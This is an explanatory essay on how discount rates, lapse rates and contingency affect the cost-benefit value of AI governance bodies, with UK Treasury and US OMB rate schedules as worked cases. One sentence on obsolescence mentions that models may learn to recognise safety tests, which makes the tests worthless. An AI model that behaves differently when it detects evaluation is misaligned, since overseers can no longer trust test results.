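# Discount rates and the long-run value of AI governance institutions

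## How discounting works, and what it does to the value of a lasting institution

An AI governance institution is a public or international body that tests, regulates or sets rules for advanced artificial intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are national examples, and there are proposals for an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body costs money from the start, because it has to hire specialists and pay for computing before it can test anything, but much of the benefit comes later. A rule against a dangerous use of AI prevents harm only once systems capable of it exist, and a testing method matters most after developers and other governments have adopted it. If the rule stays in force for generations, most of the people who benefit from it have not yet been born.

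Governments and economists use discounting to compare costs and benefits in different years, reducing each future sum by a percentage, the discount rate, for every year of delay. For an institution whose costs come first and whose benefits continue indefinitely, the choice of rate can determine whether the benefits outweigh the costs. The result can also depend on how long the institution's effects last and whether they would have happened without it.

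### Present value and the Ramsey rule

The present value of a project is the sum of its benefits minus its costs, each discounted according to how many years away it is. At an annual discount rate of r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)^t today, with all sums adjusted for inflation. At 3%, £100 in ten years is worth about £74 now, and £100 in a century is worth about £5. At 7%, £100 in a century is worth about 12p. Because discounting compounds like interest on a debt, a small change in the rate can greatly change the weight of distant benefits, as Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change*.

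A standard way to choose r is the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg

Delta (δ) is pure time preference, the part of the rate that discounts later wellbeing only because it is later. The product μg is the wealth effect, the part that reflects richer people gaining less from an extra pound. Yearly growth in consumption per head is g, and μ (mu) measures how fast the gain from an extra pound falls as people grow richer. A person who consumes twice as much gets half as much wellbeing from the extra pound if μ is 1, and a quarter as much if μ is 2.

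Few people have a view about μ in the abstract, but Greaves describes a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson that shows which value their judgments imply. A planner transfers money from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000, and some of it is lost on the way. A person who would approve of the transfer with losses of up to 60% is committed to a μ of 1, while a person who would accept losses of only up to 40% is committed to about 0.55.

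The rule follows from how much wellbeing an extra pound adds in different years. In year t, it adds wellbeing in proportion to c^(−μ), where c is consumption per head in that year. When c grows by g a year, the wellbeing added by an extra pound falls by about μg a year, and discounting later wellbeing reduces its value by a further δ a year. An investment that gives up a pound of consumption now therefore has to earn at least δ + μg a year to avoid reducing total discounted wellbeing.

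Another reason to discount, missing from the basic formula, is that the benefit may never arrive. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance for British government departments, adds a term L for catastrophic risk, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. L accounts for one percentage point of the guidance's 3.5% rate. It is the same for a railway as for a safety institute, and does not include the chance that a particular institute closes.

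Some economists prefer to base the discount rate on market returns, because public money could have earned a return in private business. Britain did roughly this until 2003, according to HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025). Greaves argues that the two methods answer different questions. The Ramsey rule shows whether a project is better than consuming the money now, while the market return shows whether another investment would be better than the project. An AI safety institute could be a better use of the money than present consumption but a worse one than a vaccine programme.

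### Money, lives and survival

An AI regulator that prevents fraud saves people money, and every part of the discount rate applies to money. People in 2080 will probably be richer than people today, so an extra pound would matter less to them, and some disaster may stop the savings from ever reaching them. Pure time preference also applies, if one accepts it. If people in 2080 are poorer instead, the wealth effect changes sign, and an extra pound to them counts for more than a pound now. This matters for a body meant to prevent disasters, because the harm it averts may fall in the futures where people have become poorer.

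HM Treasury discounts health at 1.5%, leaving out the wealth effect because an extra year of life does not bring less wellbeing when incomes have risen. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, would instead convert health into money and discount it like everything else. The two approaches give nearly the same present value if the money value of a year of life rises by 2% a year, because that rise cancels a 2% wealth effect. Applying the full rate to a fixed money value per life would be a mistake, because it would give future people's lives less weight on the grounds that those people are richer.

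The formula fits humanity's survival worst. Survival determines whether later people exist at all, so the diminishing value of an extra pound is no reason to discount the benefit. The only remaining reasons are pure time preference and the chance that the benefit never arrives. The Ramsey rule also applies only to small changes along a path on which the number of people is already fixed, as Greaves explains, and preventing extinction is a large change that affects how many people will live. Adding up wellbeing in the same way here assumes that a future with more people is better in proportion to the wellbeing they add, which is a contested ethical position that no choice of discount rate can settle.

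### Should later wellbeing count for less?

The choice of δ therefore matters a good deal when lives or survival are at stake. If δ is 3%, one death today is as bad as 19 deaths a hundred years from now.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, thought any such discount "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. His objection rests on impartiality, since a headache is equally bad whichever year it happens in. Greaves gives two further arguments. In the first, a woman could live either in this century or in the next. The later life would be slightly better for her and the choice would affect nobody else, yet a positive δ can rank the later life lower. The second argument concerns the past. If earlier wellbeing always counts for more, deaths in the Middle Ages were worse than deaths now, which is absurd. If the discount applies only to the future, the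 same person will judge a trade-off between two dates one way beforehand and another way afterwards, despite having learned nothing new.

The Stern Review, a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, took Ramsey's position. It set δ at 0.1% a year, solely to account for the chance that humanity dies out and the later benefit reaches nobody. With μ at 1 and growth at 1.3%, the discount rate came to 1.4%.

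Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that the Review's call for immediate action depended on its near-zero δ. (Nordhaus writes "social discount rate" for δ alone, not for r.) He argued that a near-zero δ did not fit the returns that capital actually earns. As a general policy, he said, it would nearly double the world's net saving rate and cut present consumption by about 14%, for the sake of descendants who, by the Review's projections, would be more than ten times richer. He also objected that it gave tiny, remote effects a huge weight. In his example, a flaw in the climate system would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On the Review's assumptions, it would be worth paying some $7 trillion today, 15% of a year's world consumption, to remove that flaw.

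The arithmetic behind that figure matters for any institution with small but permanent effects. A loss that is a fixed share of output grows as output grows. When μ is 1, the wealth effect roughly cancels that growth, so only δ reduces the present value of distant losses, and at 0.1% a year it does so very slowly.

Nordhaus's own calculations weaken the appeal to the market as an argument about δ. In DICE, his model of the economy and the climate, the best carbon price for 2005 was $17 a ton with δ starting at 3%, and $159 with δ at 0.1%. But when he kept δ at 0.1% and raised μ from 1 to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed saving and returns, the price fell to under $20. Market evidence therefore constrains the sum δ + μg but does not settle δ itself. Someone who agrees with Ramsey about impartiality can accept all of Nordhaus's evidence about capital markets and conclude that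 μ is higher than Stern supposed. This option is unavailable when the benefit is lives or survival, because the wealth effect no longer applies and a higher μ cannot make up for a δ of zero.

The other arguments for a positive δ are moral or political. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, held that morality permits people to favour their own generation, just as it permits them to favour their own children. He also calculated that, under plausible-looking conditions, a δ of zero would require a society to save more than two thirds of its income. Ramsey had run into the same problem, since his rule implied that a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Greaves reports that the usual reply, made by several philosophers, is that later wellbeing can matter just as much without anyone having a duty to maximise the total. On that view, the huge sacrifices are a reason to limit the duty, but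 they don't support the claim that a later headache is less bad than one now.

A different argument, based on democracy, is that people discount their own futures and perhaps a government should respect that. But impatience about one's own life does not obviously justify impatience about other people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) contain an example of this distinction. Ramsey defended discounting in an after-dinner talk to friends, some time before he condemned it in print. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests that Ramsey had not changed his mind, because the talk concerned his personal discount rate and the paper concerned the rate for a whole society.

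Specialists have not settled the value of δ, the rate of pure time preference. Freeman and Groom found in June 2026 that both 0 and 0.5% were plausible, and recommended that Britain keep 0.5%. At that rate, wellbeing a century from now gets about 61% of the weight of wellbeing today, so even people who accept some pure time preference need not dismiss the distant future.

### Persistence, contingency and the lapse rate

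The flaw in Nordhaus's example is worth $7 trillion to remove partly because it is certain to last forever. If it had a 1% chance each year, starting now, of ending by itself, removing it would be worth about 99% less. Stern similarly allows for an annual chance of extinction, but benefits can also stop in other ways. A parliament can close an institute, a court can strike down its rules, or the technology can change until the rules no longer apply to anything.

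Persistence is how long an effect lasts, which can differ from how long the institution that produced it lasts. A regulator might close after ten years and leave behind a testing standard that companies follow for fifty, or it might survive for a century while companies ignore it. An effect can outlast its cause through path dependence, in which early events change which later outcomes are likely. Contingency is how much an outcome depended on an action, rather than being likely anyway. A safety standard written by an institute may last for two hundred years and still have low contingency if another body would have written much the same one soon afterwards.

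The lapse rate λ (lambda) is the yearly probability that a body, or the effect it produces, comes to an end. Take a benefit of b a year. The chance that it is still there in year t is (1 − λ)^t, and discounting divides it by (1 + r)^t. Adding up all the years from the first onwards gives a present value of

b(1 − λ)/(r + λ)

With no risk of lapse, this reduces to b/r. The lapse rate sits beside r in the denominator, so it works almost like an addition to the discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, a benefit of £50m a year is worth £1,667m if it is sure to last, and £808m if it has a 3% chance of lapsing each year. A 6% discount rate with no lapse would give nearly the same value, £833m. But the two rates are alike only in their arithmetic. Unlike δ, λ is a forecast that people can check against the record of how long public bodies and their rules survive. They can also try to lower λ by, for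 example, writing the rules into a treaty.

An invented example shows how large the combined effect of the two rates can be. A body costs £100m a year for ten years. From the eleventh year, its rules prevent £50m of harm a year, at no further cost, for as long as they remain in force. Any risk that the rules lapse also begins in that year. Costs and benefits fall at the end of each year.

| Discount rate | Lapse rate | Present value of costs | Present value of benefits | Net |
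|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0 | £702m | £363m | −£339m |
| 3% | 0 | £853m | £1,240m | +£387m |
| 3% | 3% | £853m | £601m | −£252m |

At a 7% discount rate, the body fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. At 3%, the rate that Freeman and Groom recommend for the first thirty years of ordinary British projects, it passes comfortably. If its rules are permanent, it breaks even at about 4.1%. But if the rules have a 3% chance of lapsing each year, it fails even at the 3% discount rate. To break even at that rate, the yearly chance of lapse can be no more than about 1.3%, which means the rules must last some 77 years on average.

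Uncertainty about λ, by contrast, raises the value of the benefits. Suppose the rules are equally likely to be permanent or to have a 6% chance of lapsing each year. The average lapse rate is still 3% at the outset, but the benefits are worth £814m, not £601m, because permanence would raise their value by far more than a 6% lapse rate would lower it. The body's benefits are now only a little below its cost. Using a single best guess for λ therefore tends to undervalue an institution that has some chance of lasting.

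The body's benefit is smaller if the same rules might have come into force without it. A 31% chance that they would have done so at the same time eliminates its advantage at a 3% discount rate, however long the rules last. More often, the question is when the rules would have come. If another government would have imposed equivalent rules in year 30, the body gets credit only for the harm it averts from year 11 to year 30, which is worth £554m against a cost of £853m. A constant yearly chance that someone else would have introduced the rules affects the calculation in the same way as a lapse rate, since in either case the body stops making a difference.

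Persistence over centuries adds much value only at low discount rates. For a benefit that begins next year and never ends, the share of present value lying beyond year 100 is 1/(1 + r)^100, which is about 5% at a rate of 3%, 37% at 1% and 90% at 0.1%. In the example at 3%, harm averted after year 100 accounts for £87m of the £1,240m, so the body would pass even if its rules were certain to lapse at the end of that year. Evidence that they would last a thousand years could hardly change the decision. At Stern's δ of 0.1%, the rate that might apply to survival, the same evidence could largely determine the decision, but only if the effect is also very unlikely to lapse. A lapse rate of 1% a year cuts the share beyond year 100 from 90% to 33%, and a lapse rate of 3% cuts it to 4%.

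## The UK AI Security Institute and the Treasury's discount rates

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted a summit on the risks of AI at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had an annual budget of about £66m in 2025. Its staff test advanced models, often before release, for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a chemical or biological weapon. They also study how people could lose control of AI systems, publish free testing software and pay for outside research. The institute has no legal power to make a company change or withhold a model, and companies give it access voluntarily.

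A test therefore prevents harm only when somebody acts on the result. That can happen within weeks, if a developer fixes a safeguard before launch, or decades later, if a method invented at the institute becomes part of a law or an international standard. Officials who want money for either kind of work have to follow *The Green Book*, HM Treasury's manual for appraising significant public spending and new regulations. The Treasury changed the manual's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026.

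### A benefit in year 125

Until that change, the standard rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% from year 31 and 2.5% from year 76, with further steps down after year 125. Each rate applies only to the years in its own band, so a benefit in year 125 is discounted at 3.5% for 30 years, 3.0% for 45 years and 2.5% for 50 years. Each pound of that benefit is worth 1/(1.035^30 × 1.03^45 × 1.025^50) today, or about £0.027.

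In their June 2026 review, Freeman and Groom recommended two new discount rate schedules. Standard projects would be discounted at 3% for the first thirty years, 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. "Social insurance" projects, which pay off mainly when society is in severe trouble, would get rates of 1.5%, 1.0% and 0.75% over the same periods. For benefits after year 125, the review recommended explicit welfare analysis, in which officials estimate how well off people would be with and without the project instead of applying a preset rate.

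Suppose one of the institute's tests becomes part of a lasting safety standard, and the standard one day prevents a loss of £1bn at today's prices. The present value of that benefit depends on when it arrives and which schedule of discount rates is used.

| Year of the £1bn benefit | Old schedule | Recommended standard schedule | Recommended social insurance schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £709m | £744m | £862m |
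| 30 | £356m | £412m | £640m |
| 75 | £94m | £136m | £409m |
| 125 | £27m | £45m | £281m |

At the institute's 2025 budget, the benefit in year 125 would justify about five months of spending under the old schedule, eight months under the recommended standard one and more than four years under the social insurance one. For a benefit in year 10, the choice of schedule changes the justified spending by about a fifth at most.

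The choice of schedule can also determine whether a whole programme passes. One example is the invented body that costs £100m a year for ten years and then prevents £50m of harm a year at no further cost, with its benefits counted only up to year 125.

| Schedule | Costs | Benefits if the rules stay in force | Benefits if the rules have a 3% yearly chance of lapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | £832m | £1,074m | £541m |
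| Recommended standard | £853m | £1,309m | £617m |
| Recommended social insurance | £922m | £2,744m | £969m |

If the rules stay in force, the body passes under all three schedules, and the cut from the old standard rates to the new ones only widens the margin. If the rules have a 3% chance of lapsing each year, the body fails under both standard schedules and narrowly passes under the social insurance one. At that level of risk, getting the social insurance rate would matter far more than the half-point cut in the headline rate.

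### What the Treasury accepted

The Treasury published a 19-page response to the review on 28 October 2026, the day it revised the Green Book (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026). According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed in the Budget that the headline rate would fall to 3%, and the government committed to reviewing the rate every five years. York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among consultants in November 2026, confirms both changes and notes that the rate had been 3.5% since 2003.

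It is unclear from those totals whether ministers accepted the recommendation of a 1.5% rate for social insurance. A department can rely on the 3% headline rate, but on this evidence the lower schedule is still a proposal by two economists.

### Does an AI safety body count as social insurance?

Freeman and Groom define social insurance projects as public programmes that reduce severe, society-wide risks and have their highest returns during deep economic decline. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism measures against the largest attacks. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project has these properties "significantly" enough to justify an exception.

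The reasoning starts from the idea that an extra pound is worth less to people as they get richer. The review recommends a μ of 1.25, at which a pound matters about 2.4 times as much to someone whose income has halved. A programme that delivers money or medicine after a disaster therefore does more good per pound than its average payoff suggests. Most public projects, such as new railways, earn most when the economy is strong and their users are well off, so the standard rate adds a risk premium of one percentage point to a 2% risk-free rate. Social insurance would get a premium of minus half a percentage point.

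Neither of the review's examples concerns AI, so the institute's case for the lower rate depends on when its benefits would arrive. Some of its work closely resembles the examples. A test that stops a model from helping terrorists make a virus prevents the kind of disaster that pandemic preparedness programmes exist for, and a cyber attack that shut down banks and power stations would also leave people poorer when it happened.

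Other AI accidents could happen during a boom. If AI systems do much of the world's work and incomes have risen far above today's forecasts, an accident might destroy a good deal of output and still leave people richer than forecast. Money saved in that future does less good than in an ordinary one. By the review's logic, a project whose benefits come mainly in boom years should be discounted at or above the standard rate.

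A rough calculation, with μ kept at 1.25, values each pound lost relative to a pound at the income people would have had on the ordinary forecast. Preventing a slump that would have halved incomes is worth about £1.51 per pound of loss. That is less than the 2.4 for relief afterwards, because the first pounds lost would have come from people who were still comfortable. If AI has made people twice as rich as forecast, preventing an accident that would have cost them a tenth of their income is worth only about 45p per pound of loss. If all the institute's benefits fell into one or other of these futures, about half of the losses it prevented would have to come from slumps for the average pound of prevented loss to be worth as much as a pound in ordinary times.

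The size of the accident changes the result less than one might expect. If the accident cut people's incomes from twice the forecast to half of it, preventing it would be worth only about 93p per pound of loss, because much of the loss would fall on people who had started out rich. The total benefit would be enormous, but the test for social insurance depends on the value of each pound, so a project can fail it even if it prevents a huge loss.

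These figures apply to money. Deaths are as bad in a boom as in a slump, and the review would have departments raise the money value of health as incomes grow, which would offset most of the discount that a boom implies. A body that mainly saves lives would therefore lose less from working in a rich future, though it would not become social insurance in the review's sense just because lives were at stake. (The Treasury's old 1.5% rate for health only happens to match the proposed social insurance rate.)

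The strongest application would ask for the lower rate only for the institute's work on biological and cyber attacks. Even then, a lower yearly rate is a crude way to account for the value of insurance. Using 1.5% instead of 3% gives a benefit in year 125 more than six times the weight, but gives a disaster averted in five years only about 8% more, even though each pound saved in that disaster may do far more good than usual. The institute's supporters often expect the greatest danger within a few years or decades, so estimating directly how much poorer people would be in each disaster would usually help them more than winning the lower rate.

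### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

The discount rate falls over time in both the old and the recommended schedules, which raises the present value of distant benefits. At a constant 3%, the £1bn benefit in year 125 would be worth £25m instead of £45m. The American economist Martin Weitzman set out the case for declining rates in 1998, basing it on uncertainty about which rate is right.

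Suppose that the right rate is either 1% or 5% for ever, with equal probability, and that nobody will learn which until after the decision. A pound in a hundred years is worth 37p today at 1% and less than 1p at 5%. The average of these present values is about 19p, equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate, 3%, would give only 5p. Over ten years the equivalent constant rate is 2.8%, close to the average, but over longer periods the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the present value, and the equivalent rate falls towards 1%.

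The French economist Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that the same uncertainty could support the opposite conclusion. He carried the cost forward, rather than discounting the future benefit to the present, and calculated what the money would have earned elsewhere. A pound invested for a hundred years grows to £2.70 at 1% and to £131.50 at 5%, an average of about £67. A project would have to return 4.3% a year to match that average, and the required rate rises towards 5% over longer periods.

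| Years until the benefit | Equivalent rate, Weitzman's method | Equivalent rate, Gollier's method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 4.8% |

A safety programme that costs £1 now and prevents a loss of £20 in a hundred years would pass by Weitzman's method, which values the benefit at £3.77 today. It would fail by Gollier's method, because the £1 would have grown to an average of £67 over the same period if invested in the market.

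Gollier and Weitzman published a joint solution in 2010, and Mark Freeman, who co-wrote the Treasury's review, published his own that year. Both original calculations wrongly average pounds from different futures as though a pound did equal good in each. People who save sensibly keep saving until a pound spent now does as much good as the proceeds of investing it. In the 1% future, £2.70 in a century does as much good as a pound now, while in the 5% future it takes £131.50. If a pound now is equally valuable in both futures, a pound in a century does about 49 times more good in the 1% future than in the 5% one.

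With that correction, Gollier's method gives the same answer as Weitzman's. Measured in pounds of the 1% future, the forgone investment is worth £2.70 in either case, since £131.50 in the 5% future divided by 49 is about £2.70. The £20 benefit is worth £20 in the 1% future and about 41p in the 5% future, an average of £10.21. Dividing £10.21 by £2.70 gives £3.77, which is Weitzman's figure. If a pound now is not equally valuable in the two cases, the probabilities have to be adjusted, but the equivalent rate still falls towards the lowest possible rate.

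The result depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If the rate were drawn afresh each year, with 1% and 5% equally likely, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the equivalent rate would stay near 3% at every horizon. How far a schedule should fall is therefore partly an empirical question. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and brief to justify much of a decline. The rate fell more, by about 0.75 percentage points over a century, only when they allowed for long periods with a different underlying growth rate. Many of the people they surveyed expected yearly growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over that time. The old schedule, which was based on American interest rates, fell somewhat further.

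Advanced AI makes the range of possible growth rates wider than two centuries of British data suggest. A wider range lowers the equivalent rate for distant years, but this doesn't help every long-lived AI body, because Weitzman's average assumes that the benefit arrives in both futures. Suppose that the programme prevents a £40 loss in only one of them, so that the expected benefit is still £20. That benefit is worth £7.39 today if the loss is in the 1% future, but only 15p if it is in the 5% future. A body that prevents accidents only in a world transformed by AI-driven growth therefore gains almost nothing from the chance that growth will be slow, because it would then have no accidents to prevent.

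### The old term for catastrophic risk

The old 3.5% rate included one percentage point, L, for catastrophic risk. According to the review, that point combined existential risk, the risk that individual people would die, and the risk that a project would become obsolete, and the guidance never specified how much each contributed. Freeman and Groom keep a 1% term but justify it as the risk premium for benefits that rise and fall with the economy. Models of consumption supported a premium of about half a point, survey answers were closer to one point, and evidence from financial markets suggested 1.9 points. Freeman and Groom chose one point as a compromise.

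The review deals with disasters in a separate term. With pure time preference at 0.5%, growth at 1.5% and μ at 1.25, the Ramsey rule gives 2.375%. The review subtracts half a percentage point for the chance of a severe economic collapse, which leaves 1.875%, and then rounds up to a risk-free rate of 2%, in line with the real return on British government bonds. The risk of catastrophe used to raise the discount rate, but now it lowers it. The two treatments are consistent, because extinction would stop a benefit from reaching anyone, while impoverishment would make the benefit matter more. The new formula allows for impoverishment but has no separate term for extinction, which is a serious gap for anyone who thinks the purpose of AI governance is to prevent extinction.

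The review removes obsolescence from the discount rate and includes it in the estimates of each project's benefits. Either method can give the same present value for one project, but a single rate for all projects cannot reflect how quickly each one goes out of date. A railway tunnel may be useful for a century, while a test for the dangerous abilities of today's chatbots may be worthless within a few years because developers replace the models or the models learn to recognise the test.

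The error can be large. Suppose that a test brings £10m of benefits a year, starting next year, but has a 25% chance each year of becoming obsolete. Discounted at 3%, it is worth about £27m. If the annual chance were only 1%, it would be worth about £248m. An official who assumed that the 1% in the old rate covered obsolescence would therefore have overvalued the test roughly tenfold. The new rate still contains a 1% term but no longer includes any allowance for obsolescence, so officials who leave obsolescence out of their benefit estimates will not account for it at all.

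This is mostly an improvement for the institute, even though it may reduce the measured value of individual tests. It requires applicants to say how long each product will be useful, and it lets the institute claim more value for work that stays useful for longer. For example, training government specialists or persuading several countries to share information about dangerous models may keep its value through many generations of models.

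### Where a fixed schedule stops being useful

The review gives two main reasons for abandoning fixed rates after year 125. The first is that nobody can measure the correct rate exactly, and errors compound. If the true rate is a quarter of a point lower than the official one, the official present value of a benefit in year 125 is about 26% too low. For a benefit in year 300, the true value is about double the official figure. The second reason is fairness between generations. Older guidance had officials repeat the calculation for very long-term projects with pure time preference set to zero. Freeman and Groom would drop that exercise, use a single rate for each level of risk and each horizon, and publish the undiscounted benefits year by year so that ministers could discuss fairness separately.

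Publishing the undiscounted figures would help ministers see when an AI body's benefits are expected. Dropping the alternative calculation seems less wise. If a programme's benefits last for centuries, whether it appears worthwhile may depend entirely on the rate of pure time preference, and the review accepts both 0 and 0.5% as plausible. A minister who saw only one present value and the undiscounted sums could not easily tell if the other rate would reverse that conclusion.

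A schedule of discount rates is unsuitable for some projects even over shorter periods. The review recommends explicit welfare analysis for "transformational" projects, which are so large or complex that they may affect the growth of the whole economy. Similarly, *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, by members of the actuaries' professional body, the IFoA, lists technological innovation among the changes whose long-term results are hard to predict or value. The AI Security Institute is small, but if its findings led the government to delay or restrict advanced AI, the decision could change how fast the economy grows, which is one of the inputs to the discount rate. Officials would then have to compare how people would live with and without the restriction, because a rate that assumes 1.5% growth would leave out part of the effect they were trying to measure.

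For irreversible changes "such as extinction or lock-in", Freeman and Groom prefer real options methods, which value the ability to wait, learn more and then choose. They are discussing environmental damage, so "extinction" most naturally means the loss of a species, but the reasoning also applies to AI. An ordinary present value calculation compares fixed plans, each with one stream of benefits. If a government releases a dangerous technology that it can never withdraw, it loses whatever it could have gained by deciding later with better information, and the streams don't include that loss. A lower discount rate would not fix this, because what is missing is the value of a choice the government no longer has. A year of testing by the institute could therefore be worth paying for even if it ended with permission to release the model, provided that a bad result could have changed the decision.

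## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and how long public agencies last

The American counterpart of Britain's institute has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Under the official announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would develop standards for testing AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, provide testing environments for researchers, and coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries.

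Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He complained about "censorship and regulations" in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which also set out the centre's new remit. The centre would still test models by voluntary agreement with their developers, but would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The remit no longer included authenticating AI-generated content.

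Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The testing work supports MacKenzie. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But Carvao has a point about the purpose of the work, since a body founded partly to align safety standards with other countries was now told to resist some of their rules.

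The centre's position became much less secure in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Between the two departures, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, though it kept testing them internally (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

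In late September Trump ordered federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page opens almost word for word as it did in 2025. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent head and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST has still announced guidance under the newest name on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

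Its funding is also uncertain. Congress provided up to $10m for the 2026 fiscal year, and a loan from a government technology fund brings the total to about $15m. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and suggested $100m. In late November Republicans still hoped to pass a bill with $100m a year for 2027 to 2029 before the new Congress opens on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

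### Circular A-4 and its changing rates

While the centre was changing names, the White House twice changed the discount rates that federal agencies use to value regulations. The rates are in Circular A-4, guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The circular would apply to a binding safety rule that relied on the centre's tests, but not to the centre's own budget.

The economist Joseph Cordes (2026) writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that OMB first recommended a discount rate of 10%, lowered it to 7% in 1992, and used both 3% and 7% in the 2003 circular. Cordes was one of eight official reviewers of the November 2023 revision, which replaced those rates with 2%. The Trump administration withdrew the revision in January 2025 and restored the 2003 text.

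OMB (2023) arrived at the 2% rate by averaging the inflation-adjusted return on ten-year government bonds from 1993 to 2022, which was 1.7%, and adding 0.3 percentage points to match a different measure of inflation. The rate stayed at 2% until 2079 and then fell in steps to 1.1% for the years 2164 to 2172. OMB calculated the decline using Weitzman's method, averaging present values across 100,000 simulated paths for future rates.

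Cordes agreed that 7% was too high as a default but doubted that the right rate was as low as the draft's 1.7%, or even 2%. Central banks had deliberately held interest rates down for part of the period OMB averaged. He suggested 3%, with 2% and 4% or 5% as alternatives. He also thought the declining schedule depended heavily on assumptions the draft did little to justify.

If its rules are permanent, the hypothetical body that costs £100m a year loses £339m at a 7% discount rate, gains £387m at 3% and gains £1,153m at 2%. An agency that follows the restored circular would have to report the results at 7% and 3%, and could reasonably conclude either that the body is worth its cost or that it is not.

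If the body started work in 2027, the falling rates after 2079 would raise the present value of its benefits up to 2172 by only about 4%, because most of that value comes from earlier years. The falling rates matter far more for a single disaster in the distant future. Preventing a $1bn loss in 2172 is worth about $85m at the end of 2026 under the 2023 schedule, compared with $56m at a constant 2%, $13m at 3% and about $51,000 at 7%.

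The revision also proposed giving more weight to people outside the United States. The 2003 text focuses on American citizens and residents and has agencies report effects abroad separately. This makes little difference for most regulations, but an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If deaths were spread evenly, the main analysis would leave out about 96% of them. Discounting at 7% instead of 2% would reduce the present value of a benefit 67 years away by about the same proportion. Cordes suggested a compromise in which agencies show the full global benefit as an upper bound and then reduce it to what Americans would be willing to pay to protect people elsewhere.

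### The case for 7%

The best argument for a high discount rate is that a rule can displace investments that would have left future people better off, which should trouble even someone with zero pure time preference. Suppose a rule costs companies £100 that they would otherwise have invested at 7%, and gives people a benefit of £500 in fifty years. At a 3% discount rate the rule passes, because that benefit is worth £114 now. But the investment would have grown to £2,946 by then, so the people the rule was supposed to help would have been much better off with the investment.

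The main reply is that using 7% accounts for lost investment through the discount rate, when it should be counted among the costs. Because profits are taxed, savers receive less than their investments earn, so the rate at which people trade present for future consumption is lower than the return on capital. Cordes agrees with the revised circular that the correct method in principle is the "shadow price of capital". An analyst first converts any displaced investment into the consumption people lose as a result, then discounts all costs and benefits at the lower rate.

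Suppose each pound invested would have yielded 7p a year for ever, and people would have spent all of that income. Discounted at 3%, the income is worth £2.33, so each pound of displaced investment counts as a cost of £2.33, compared with £1 for a pound of displaced consumption. On these figures, the invented body passes at 3% if no more than about a third of its cost comes out of investment.

The two methods can differ greatly for benefits in the distant future. The shadow price increases the cost once, by a factor of at most 2.33 in this example. A 7% rate reduces the benefit further with each year of delay, so a benefit in year 100 has about 1/45 of the weight it would have at 3%.

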